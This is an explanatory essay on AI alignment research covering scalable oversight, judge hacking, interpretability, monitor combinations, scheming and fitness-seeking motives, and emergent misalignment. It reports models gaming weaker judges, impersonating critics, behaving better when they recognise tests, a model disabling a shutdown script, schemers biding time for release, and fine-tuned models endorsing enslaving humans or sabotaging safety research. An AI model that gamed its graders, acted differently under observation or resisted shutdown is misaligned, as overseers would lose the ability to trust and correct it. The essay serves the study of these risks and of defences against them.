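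Carlsmith hopes that AIs will speed up work on both approaches. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested this on training a strong model with a weaker model as its teacher. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed more of the gap between the teacher's performance and the strong model's full ability than human researchers did, but they also cheated in ways that Anthropic had not anticipated. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results "vanished in production". Anthropic concluded that designing good evaluations is now the main bottleneck in alignment research, so handing the research to AIs does not remove the need to judge what they produce.

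### How well weaker overseers judge stronger models

To measure how far scalable oversight can go, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting past it. They rated the models with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91%. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap if each trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then became the next overseer. The estimated success rate was 51.7% when the overseer judged a debate, 13.5% when it had to identify a hidden enemy in the party game Mafia, 10.0% when it looked for sabotage in a program, and 9.4% when it tried to keep a simulated AI from escaping. The rates were lower for stronger opponents.

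These figures only roughly indicate how well real oversight would work. People could often spot the sabotage easily, and the escapes were role-play. The debate result assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge. Still, success depended so much on the game that a good result in one kind of oversight is clearly weak evidence about the others.

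Help from an AI does not always improve a person's judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with different kinds of AI assistance. On 280 examples, showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made no significant difference to their accuracy. Showing them search results and selected evidence raised their accuracy significantly, to 73.3%, and also worked significantly better than a debate. The other kinds of assistance may have helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong.

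*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic is useful. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. The strong model argued for its answer either unopposed or with a critic that could disagree. In three of the five pairs of models tested, the critic improved the judge's score, which counted right and wrong answers equally, by 7 to 16 percentage points. It made no significant difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic was present. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

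Those experiments tested judges on answers from models that had not trained against them. Shah's argument is about what happens when a judge's verdicts become rewards. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, rewarding them whenever another model accepted their answers. The judges could not see the correct answers and did not change during training. The results for the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), include these:

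| Judge | Answers accepted, before → after | Answers correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one answer in which the larger trained model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Rewards based on the correct answers raised this model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while rewards from the judges produced no detectable improvement. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even with rewards based on the correct answers, so the judges can't be the only reason it failed to improve.

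In Wang's experiments, how badly a judge was fooled depended more clearly on how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start than on how capable it was relative to the model it was judging. Many researchers expect judges to fail mainly because that model is more capable. The result suggests that being more capable than the agent is not enough to make a judge safe to train against. It may not hold for an overseer far less capable than the agent, because the models were small and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model in training.

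*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), with Shah as last author, describes a larger experiment with a weaker judge. The researchers trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. The model's accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6%, then fell while the rewards kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, the model was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of its solutions.

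In another version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned rewards for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference.

Both experiments support the first step of Shah's argument, because the judges' mistakes shaped what the models learned to do. They also show how far current judges are from the accuracy Shah's argument requires. The experiments don't show whether the models acquired a motive to please the judge or only a collection of habits that won its approval.

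The critic also caused problems. When Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of its criticisms, it won almost every time by writing more, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words solved this, but they can leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. They could detect these problems because they had the correct answer to every problem they set. On tasks without an answer key, developers would see the rewards rising but could not directly tell that the work was getting worse.

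## The case for using both because neither is reliable alone

The models in those experiments learned to fool their judges, but Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks interpretability has problems about as deep as those with testing behaviour. Until 2025, he thought deception was a good reason to look inside a model instead, because a deceptive AI can tell people whatever they want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal workings.

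Nanda expects that no current line of research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). "Highly reliable" means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda therefore wants overseers to combine several imperfect methods, including reading a model's internal state and watching what it does.

### Why it is hard to be sure about motives

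The tools for interpreting a network are noisy. Sparse autoencoders lose part of every activation, and researchers can misread the features they find. Nanda thinks models have a "long tail" of special cases and half-learned habits alongside the mechanisms researchers can understand. He guesses that important abilities such as deception are among the understandable mechanisms, but he isn't sure.

It is also hard to measure how much the tools miss, because nobody has a verified account of what a network is doing to check them against. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but couldn't tell what the smaller error meant in practice. The team had also predicted that classifiers built from the autoencoders' features would cope better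 with unfamiliar situations, but mostly they did not.

The most serious problem with no longer checking plans is that it is hard to show that a motive is absent. Finding a mechanism for deceiving people would tell researchers something important, but if they don't find one, they may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%. Current tools probably explain far less than any of these. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

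One of Nanda's readers suggested that researchers could get around this if they understood 99.9% of a model, by running only that part and leaving out the rest, along with anything hidden there. Another reader agreed in principle, but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. The proposal could also fail if researchers count a feature as understood because it has a sensible label. The feature's exact strength may carry other information, which would remain in the part they run.

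Nanda is not very confident in these predictions, and makes an exception for research done by large numbers of capable AIs. Those AIs might find methods that people wouldn't, and might also inspect every feature of a model one by one, which would take people far too long.

### What reading a network adds

Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing, because a method can be useful without being reliable. One use is monitoring that takes little compute. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes are simple and boring but actually work. A probe could monitor everything an agent does and, whenever it detects something suspicious, trigger a check that takes more compute, such as having another model read the chain of thought.

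This arrangement saves money but misses more harmful actions than running both checks on every action. Suppose the probe flags 95% of harmful actions and the second check catches 90% of the harmful actions it is run on. Together they catch 85.5%, because the second check is run only on actions the probe has flagged. If overseers ran both checks on every action and stopped anything that either one caught, they would catch 99.5%, provided the two fail independently.

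Interpretability can also improve behavioural tests. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. Google DeepMind recounts that the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to weaken the model's representation of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They understood little about how the model recognised tests, and they derived the steering direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used this case to argue for simple methods, since steering had worked better than more complex ones.

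The 8% is an imprecise estimate of how the model would behave in real use, because the steering only partly removed the problem and could have caused some of the bad behaviour itself. But the 8% still showed that the original result was no reason for confidence.

A third use is investigating strange behaviour. If an agent puts a security flaw into important code, overseers need to know whether it did so deliberately. Tools that read the network may suggest explanations that nobody had considered, which researchers can test in other ways. Sometimes researchers don't need such tools. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown did,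 the model always complied.

### Amodei's bet and what followed

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei was more hopeful than Nanda. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. Anthropic aimed for it to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. But Amodei worried that interpretability might not be ready in time, because AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

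The two positions are closer than they look, because a scan that detects most problems could still fall far short of 99.9%. Amodei also expected developers to use the scan alongside training, as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. He and Nanda disagree mainly about how far the tools will improve, and the evidence since then has favoured Nanda's caution.

By December 2025, Nanda's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, a goal it called "far out of reach". Besides the errors of sparse autoencoders, the team pointed to self-repair. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate and obscure what the disabled part normally does. Agents make the problem harder, because their behaviour emerges over many steps of writing text, using tools and responding to the results. The team did not rule out that full reverse-engineering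 could work with more time.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that the team used to focus on fully understanding how networks work, and now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The strongest kind of replacement now looks further away, because it requires a complete account of an agent's motives, and both teams have stopped treating that as their main goal. These changes don't rule out Amodei's scan, which could detect many problems without explaining the whole network.

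Lindsey's reasons for the change are also reasons not to rely on behaviour alone. In 2025, Nanda thought reading the chain of thought was a more promising way to monitor models than interpretability. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If less of a model's reasoning can be read in its chain of thought, overseers will have a greater need for tools that read activations, even if those tools haven't become more reliable.

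In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that developers should use several independent safeguards, including training models on a written set of values, looking inside them (interpretability) and monitoring them in use. Interpretability is particularly valuable because it could in principle reveal what a model would do in a situation that nobody can test. Amodei compares this to opening a watch that keeps good time and finding a part that will fail next month.

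### An audit and a plan checker

A worked example shows what overseers gain by combining the two. Suppose that 5% of agents have a harmful motive, and that an audit finds 80% of such motives and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 agents, 50 have the motive. The audit finds 40 of them, and the developers release the other 960 agents, including 10 with the motive. The chance that an agent with a clean audit has the motive is therefore

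(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 1%

Suppose each agent with the motive proposes 20 harmful plans, and a plan checker has a 90% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all 20 of an agent's plans is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 88%.

That figure assumes that overseers block the plans they catch but let the agent carry on. If they withdraw the agent the first time they catch it, the chance that it does any harm falls to 10%. For 1,000 agents, the averages are:

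| Safeguards | Agents that carry out a harmful plan | Harmful plans carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1,000 |
| Audit only | 10 | 200 |
| Checker only, blocking plans | 44 | 100 |
| Audit and checker, blocking plans | 9 | 20 |
| Checker only, withdrawing agents | 5 | 6 |
| Audit and checker, withdrawing agents | 1 | 1 |

With the audit alone, far fewer agents do harm than with the blocking checker, but they carry out twice as many harmful plans. If auditors miss a motive, every plan that comes from it goes ahead. A checker stops most of those plans, but each new attempt is another chance for it to fail, so its misses accumulate. The audit is better when a single harmful plan could be catastrophic, because the number of agents that carry one out then matters most. If the harms are small and add up, the number of plans matters more, which favors the checker.

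Withdrawing agents works so well in this example because a caught plan is also evidence about the agent's motive. In practice, though, a checker will sometimes flag harmless plans. If it flags one in every 1,000, an agent that makes 10,000 harmless plans will set off about ten false alarms, and overseers who withdrew every flagged agent would have none left. They would need to find out whether a flagged plan came from a harmful motive, an honest mistake or an error by the checker, and tools for reading the agent's reasons could help.

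The example also assumes the audit's success rate is known. Researchers can measure that rate on models in which they have planted a motive, but motives that arise on their own may be harder to find. If the audit finds only 40% of those, the chance of a harmful motive after a clean result is 3% instead of 1%.

### When both fail in the same cases

The benefit of combining safeguards depends heavily on whether they fail independently. In general,

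P(both miss) = P(audit misses) × P(checker misses, given that the audit missed)

If the failures are independent, this is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, for an agent's first harmful plan.

Now suppose that the checker still catches 90% of harmful plans overall, but it catches every harmful plan from 45 of the 50 agents with the motive and none from the other five. Suppose also that those five are among the ten that the audit misses. The second factor in the formula, the checker's miss rate for agents that the audit misses, rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the chance that both miss rises to 10%. Even if overseers withdraw every agent they catch, the five agents carry out all 100 of their harmful plans, compared with about one plan in total when the failures are independent. The audit adds nothing to the checker in this case, although each has the same success rate as before.

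If the audit and the checker rely on the same readings of the agent's activations, both will miss a motive that involves a concept the interpretability tools never pick up. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours in July 2025, summarised Nanda's hope as picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps.

An AI that checks plans may also share some of the agent's weaknesses. In a related point about using AI systems to keep one another in check, Amodei says that developers across the industry use similar training techniques, which may fail in the same way in many systems at once. A checker built from the same model as the agent might therefore miss plans that the agent wrongly considers acceptable.

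Reading activations and judging behaviour may fail in different cases. Companies work hard to train models to sound friendly and helpful, so a model's words may be a poor guide to its motives. Training puts less direct pressure on its activations, unless developers start rewarding the model for activations that look good. Nanda argues that interpretability is valuable even if it is no more accurate than other methods, as long as it provides some information and makes different mistakes. To find out whether its mistakes are different, researchers would have to try both methods on the same models and count how often both fail, because separate success rates don't show how much the failures overlap.

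### What testing can show about absence

Behavioural tests can't prove that an agent will never do something, but they can limit how often it does it. Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each test. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence:

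(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

An agent that passes 3,000 tests without a failure probably fails less than 0.1% of the time, but it could still fail almost 1,000 times if it takes a million actions. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

The tests must also be independent and resemble the situations the agent will face. Three thousand rewordings of one scenario may provide little more information than the original. And a perfect record in familiar situations is little evidence about unfamiliar ones, as with the CoinRun agent.

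An agent that recognises tests creates a worse problem, because it can behave differently in them than in real use. If Anthropic had run 3,000 independent tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and seen no misaligned behaviour, the formula would have put the rate below 0.1%. With steering, the rate was roughly 8%. The 0.1% limit would still have been correct for the model's behaviour when it thinks it is in a test.

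### What a proof would need

A mathematical proof could cover situations that nobody has tested. Researchers can already prove some things about small networks, and understanding the mechanism makes the proofs much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved statements of the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

Here t is an input drawn from a specified distribution, l is the correct answer, M(t) is the model's output, and f is a rule for scoring it. The statement guarantees that the model's average score is at least b.

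Researchers trained 151 small single-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so they could prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This would be infeasible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible prompts just four pieces long.

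The researchers then worked out how the models solve the task. A model pays more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof that uses these facts can deal with many inputs at once:

| Method of proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
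| Use part of the explanation | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use much more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but the shorter proofs guarantee less. A proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out, and Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases add up quickly. If 100 unexplained parts of a network can each raise or lower a score by 0.1, random effects mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 1. A proof that can't rule out all of them changing the score in the same direction has to allow for a change of 10. In some of the proofs, this reduced the guaranteed accuracy to almost zero, although the real errors were small.

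Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about the typical case instead of the worst case. That would be reasonable if the unexplained parts of the network are noise. It is riskier when the concern is a hidden motive, because a motive would make many parts work together, and a calculation that assumes they don't could miss it.

Compact proofs may be useful before they can guarantee anything about a large model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, because a better explanation gives a shorter proof and a stronger guarantee. This would give researchers an objective measure of progress, which Nanda finds lacking.

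More recent work has automated part of the process. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. The method provides guarantees that hold across continuous ranges of inputs, not only the examples tested. It relies on programs that verify properties of neural networks. These programs are improving quickly but are still of limited use on state-of-the-art models.

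Even with much better programs, researchers would have to state exactly what they want to prove. "Returns the largest number" is easy to express mathematically, but "has no motive to deceive its overseers" is not. Lewis Smith, a researcher on Nanda's team, argues that using interpretability against deception probably requires first working out how descriptions of an agent's intentions relate to descriptions of its mechanisms. Researchers could avoid the word "motive" and prove a limit on how often the agent produces harmful plans, but they would then have to define "harmful plan" precisely and specify how likely the agent is to meet each kind of situation. An average over those situations could still hide a rare one in which the agent always causes harm.

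## Whether an agent's motives can be predicted from its training

Developers who can't prove what a finished network will do might still be able to predict it from how they trained it, since they chose the examples and the rewards. If a given kind of training reliably produced a given motive, they would know what the agent cared about before it made any plans.

### What a reward does to a network

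Turner's point that rewards change a network without necessarily becoming what it wants follows from how reinforcement learning works. In its basic form, the algorithm changes the network's weights θ after each action by

Δθ = η Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, and η scales the change to the weights. The return, Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, adds up the rewards that followed the action, with later ones counting for less if γ is below one. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient, ∇ log π, makes that action more likely. The return only affects how far the weights move and, if it is negative, reverses their direction.

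The formula doesn't require the network to represent the reward, but it also doesn't rule out a motive to get reward. If an agent works out how its developers score it and acts accordingly, it will get high returns, and training will strengthen that habit.

### Motives that selection cannot separate

The behavioral selection model (December 2025) describes a kind of natural selection in which a motive gains influence over an agent to the extent that training and developers select the behaviour it causes. *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from Redwood Research, the AI safety group behind the model, describes three families of motive that could do as well as possible under such selection. They differ in whether the agent wants the reward its actions earn, the resulting influence over how the released model behaves, or the further effects of that influence on the world.

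A fitness-seeker wants the influence itself, or something just before it in the chain, such as the reward. A schemer wants one of the further effects, and performs well in training so that it can bring that effect about later. Agents in the third family have a mixture of motives from earlier in the chain, such as wanting tests to pass and wanting code to look tidy, that together happen to produce behaviour that does well.

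Suppose developers train a programming agent with tests that accept a program only if it works. An agent that wants to write working programs, one that wants high scores and one that is waiting for its release will all submit the same programs. If f₁ and f₂ are the factors by which each round of training multiplies the influence of two motives, then after n rounds

odds = starting odds × (f₁ / f₂)ⁿ

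If two motives produce the same behaviour, they earn the same reward, and the odds between them never change however long training lasts. But if one has an advantage of just 1% per round, 1,000 rounds multiply its odds by about 21,000, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become about 21 to 1. Developers can therefore learn a lot from rewards about which motive an agent has, but only when the candidate motives would have produced different behaviour in training.

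Which of those motives an agent ends up with depends on their starting odds, which Redwood Research calls "implicit priors". One argument is that a single goal that applies everywhere is reinforced in more situations than a collection of narrow ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. Another is that a schemer has to keep checking whether good performance still serves its long-term goal. Training never rewards that extra reasoning, so it may fade and leave a fitness-seeker. Neither argument provides an estimate of the odds.

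The order of training can also matter. If the programming agent learns to care about working programs before it learns about scoring, acting on that motive already earns it full marks, so a later motive to get high scores has no advantage that would let it replace the first. If the agent learns about scoring first, it could end up motivated by high scores instead.

### Agents that want to be selected

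Redwood Research argues that fitness-seekers that want something other than reward are about as plausible as those that want reward, and carry different risks. Researchers have often discussed fitness-seekers as if they all wanted reward. A fitness-seeker might want a high reward for the whole task, a high return on its current action, or to be the model that its developers release. When the only reward comes at the end of a task and the discount factor γ is one, the return on every action equals the reward for the task, so the first two kinds of agent behave identically. They behave differently when different actions earn different rewards, or when the algorithm limits how much one action can change the network.

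The distinction matters most when developers look for bad motives. They could run an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the agent control over its own reward in an isolated computer. If it believes the offer, an agent that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows that its developers will then retrain it. An agent that wants to be released should refuse, just as an agent with good motives would.

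If developers respond to a failed test by training until the agent passes, they may just replace the first agent with the second. Passing the test after such training is much weaker evidence than passing it before. Redwood Research doesn't expect real agents to fit these types neatly, and considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

### Predicting what small agents will pursue

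When agents are small enough to train by the hundred, researchers can measure how often a given kind of training produces a given motive. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents learned one goal each, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of each agent on eight possible second goals, giving 108 agents in all. They later added agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, for a total of 298.

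The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal. Training had not specified how the agents should choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers scored each object using three-quarters of an agent's pairs, the scores correctly predicted 89.7% of the agent's clear preferences in the remaining pairs.

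An agent trained only to find red crosses would have earned the same rewards whether it learned to pursue red things or crosses. In practice it went mainly for crosses, while an agent trained on red diamonds went mainly for red things. Agents usually preferred shape to colour. Of all the features, they preferred crosses most and black, the colour of the maze walls, least.

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young developed a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with a list w of ten numbers, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

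v = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's features and S is a table that describes how readily agents learn each feature and how much learning one affects another. The predicted chance that the agent goes to an object when nothing else is in the maze is eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). The simulation adjusts w step by step to make reaching the training goal more likely, and a second term in the objective stops it once the goal's value reaches a fixed level. The final w from one stage of training becomes the starting point for the next.

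Suppose, for simplicity, that agents learn all features equally easily, every value starts at zero, and training stops when the goal is worth 2. Training on blue diamonds makes "blue" and "diamond" worth 1 each. If the agent then trains on red diamonds, they are already worth 1 because of their shape, so "red" and "diamond" each need to gain only half a point.

| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond |
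|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue diamonds, then red diamonds | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Red diamonds, then blue diamonds | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The agent in the second row would choose a blue diamond over a red one, even though its latest training rewarded only red ones. The real agents showed the same effects. Features of the first goal kept much of their value after training on the second, and a feature shared by both goals gained value and hindered learning of the new feature.

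Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 settings to all 298 agents and compared the full method with simpler versions. The error in this table would be zero for a perfect forecast:

| Method | Error | Clear preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of training | 0.153 | 87.1% |
| Ignores effects of one feature on another | 0.177 | 84.2% |
| Uses only the last stage of training | 0.204 | 77.3% |
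| Gives every outcome an equal chance | 0.368 | – |

Fitting scores separately to each agent's observed choices needed 7,152 numbers and still left an error of 0.092. The full method therefore closed almost four-fifths of the gap between the error from guessing and the lowest error that scores of this kind can achieve. Its error was only slightly higher, at 0.153, on courses of training it had not been fitted to. After being fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted agents with two, with a higher error of 0.185.

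Accuracy falls from 87.7% to 79.0% when the runs in which an agent reached neither object, which are easier to predict, are left out. The order of training also explained little of the overall variation, although it made a large difference for some pairs of goals. The method can't be used to predict the first agent of a new kind, because it requires training and testing many similar agents to find out which features they learn most readily. Brown and Young used one type of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze. Goals in the maze divide neatly into colours and shapes, but there is no similar list of a language model's possible motives.

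### Emergent misalignment

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small dataset.

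The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also said that AIs should enslave humans and suggested dangerous cures for boredom. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Another group soon got misaligned answers 40% of the time by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports.

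*Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) narrowed down the cause by changing the training data. The effect disappeared when the code was secure, and almost disappeared when the user had asked for insecure code and given a reason. Both insecure versions contained the same flaws, so the flaws alone could not explain the change. The two versions differed in whether the assistant was deceiving someone.

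Anthropic later found the same effect in more realistic training. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks became more broadly misaligned and even tried to sabotage safety research when Anthropic used it on a real codebase. Evans describes this in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, along with an unintended case. Anthropic trained models to help with any request, including harmful ones, to measure their capabilities, and some of them turned out to have malicious tendencies of their own.

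### A bad character or a resemblance to the data

Evans's main explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. A malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to slip flaws into a beginner's code, so each example makes the assistant slightly more malicious. The model could learn to be malicious only when writing code, but that character would be unlike anyone in the text the model first learned from. And since every example shows bad behaviour, nothing in the fine-tuning data pushes the model to stay good elsewhere.

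Experiments on models' internal activations support part of this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions associated with character that was already in the model before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

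In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model switches to a generally evil character. A model that had done so should behave badly whether or not a prompt resembles its training data. They measured how far the original model's activations for 822 test prompts were from its average activation on the training prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when this distance was smaller, with an average correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

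When Li and colleagues instead told four models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. But the results varied widely between models, and in one of them the instruction produced about as strong a pattern as fine-tuning did. The comparison therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning always works differently from playing a character.

Their other results are stronger evidence against one common cause. Presenting the same content as code instead of as advice or conversation roughly halved the misalignment. When they took a direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced them to 1.3%.

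The two accounts can be combined. Fine-tuning may strengthen a character the model already knows, but bring it out mainly in situations that resemble the training data. The model would then behave badly mainly in those situations, like the man in Turner's holiday home. This would fit an experiment Evans describes, in which researchers fine-tuned a model on ordinary recipes mixed with seafood recipes that contained an undisclosed poison. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

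Some of the effect may also depend on incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length explained most of the apparent success of using a few good examples to cure misaligned models almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can behave badly in quite different ways, so a theory that correctly predicted the rate could still be wrong about what the model would do.

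### Whether anyone predicted it

Evans told 80,000 Hours in mid-2026 that he knew of no theory that had predicted emergent misalignment. His team had also described the experiment to a small group of people without revealing the result, and the group didn't expect it. The team found a related effect by accident when they fine-tuned a model to answer with bird names that were common in the 19th century. The model began to behave as if it lived then, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention.

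Researchers have since become better at predicting where the effect will appear. Li and colleagues need only the original model and the training data to rank prompts by risk, but their correlation is for averages of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between individual ones. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used activations from before fine-tuning to predict scores for individual questions, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation. Fitting the predictor, however, required scores from models that had already been fine-tuned.

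Both methods start from data that researchers already know can cause misalignment. They can predict which questions will bring it out, but not whether a new and apparently harmless dataset will cause it. For example, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, expecting the most downvoted answers to cause misalignment. Those answers did increase misalignment, but so did the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree.

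### Tracing behaviour back to the data

Developers can also work backwards, from something an agent did to the examples that taught it to do so. The natural definition of an example's influence is the difference it makes:

influence of z = B(D) − B(D without z)

B(D) is how often a model trained on the dataset D shows the behaviour. Directly measuring an example's effect on B(D) means retraining the model without that example, so for large datasets researchers usually have to estimate the effect or look for examples that resemble the behaviour.

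Even a perfect measurement of each training example's influence can mislead when the examples have a combined effect. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes and life, all of which were true of Adolf Hitler. The model came to call itself Hitler and to express his political views, which the data never mentioned. About 70 of the facts were enough to produce this change, so the influence of any single fact would have been close to zero, although together they caused all of it. A filter that examined the facts one at a time would have passed them all, because each was harmless by itself.

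Looking for suspicious content in training data can also mislead because the content's effect on a model can depend on its format. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation that grew stronger in misaligned models. Strengthening individual features made up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, so the features did affect behavior. Fine-tuning models on human-written documents connected with these features did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers generated from the same content did.

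Sometimes reading a model's training data would not reveal the preferences the model will learn from it. In another of Evans's experiments, a model that had been given a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any numbers with a known connection to owls and trained a second model on the rest, and the second model came to prefer owls too. The preference transferred well only when both models were built from the same original model, which suggests that the numbers carried traces of the first model's weights rather than a hidden message.

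The most convincing evidence about causes still comes from training models on two versions of a dataset that differ in one respect, as Evans's team did when it varied the reasons given for requesting insecure code. This comparison can show that a feature of the data causes a behaviour, but researchers have to suspect that feature before they can test it.

### From mazes to frontier models

Developers can now predict most of the clear preferences of a familiar kind of maze agent before training begins, though they will get one in eight wrong. For language models with around 30 billion parameters, they can predict which prompts are most likely to bring out the effects of a dataset they know to be harmful. No comparable forecast exists for the most capable models, which go through many stages of training on different kinds of data and rewards. Their developers mostly learn what training has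 done by testing the models afterwards, or by searching for a cause once something has gone wrong, as Anthropic has done.
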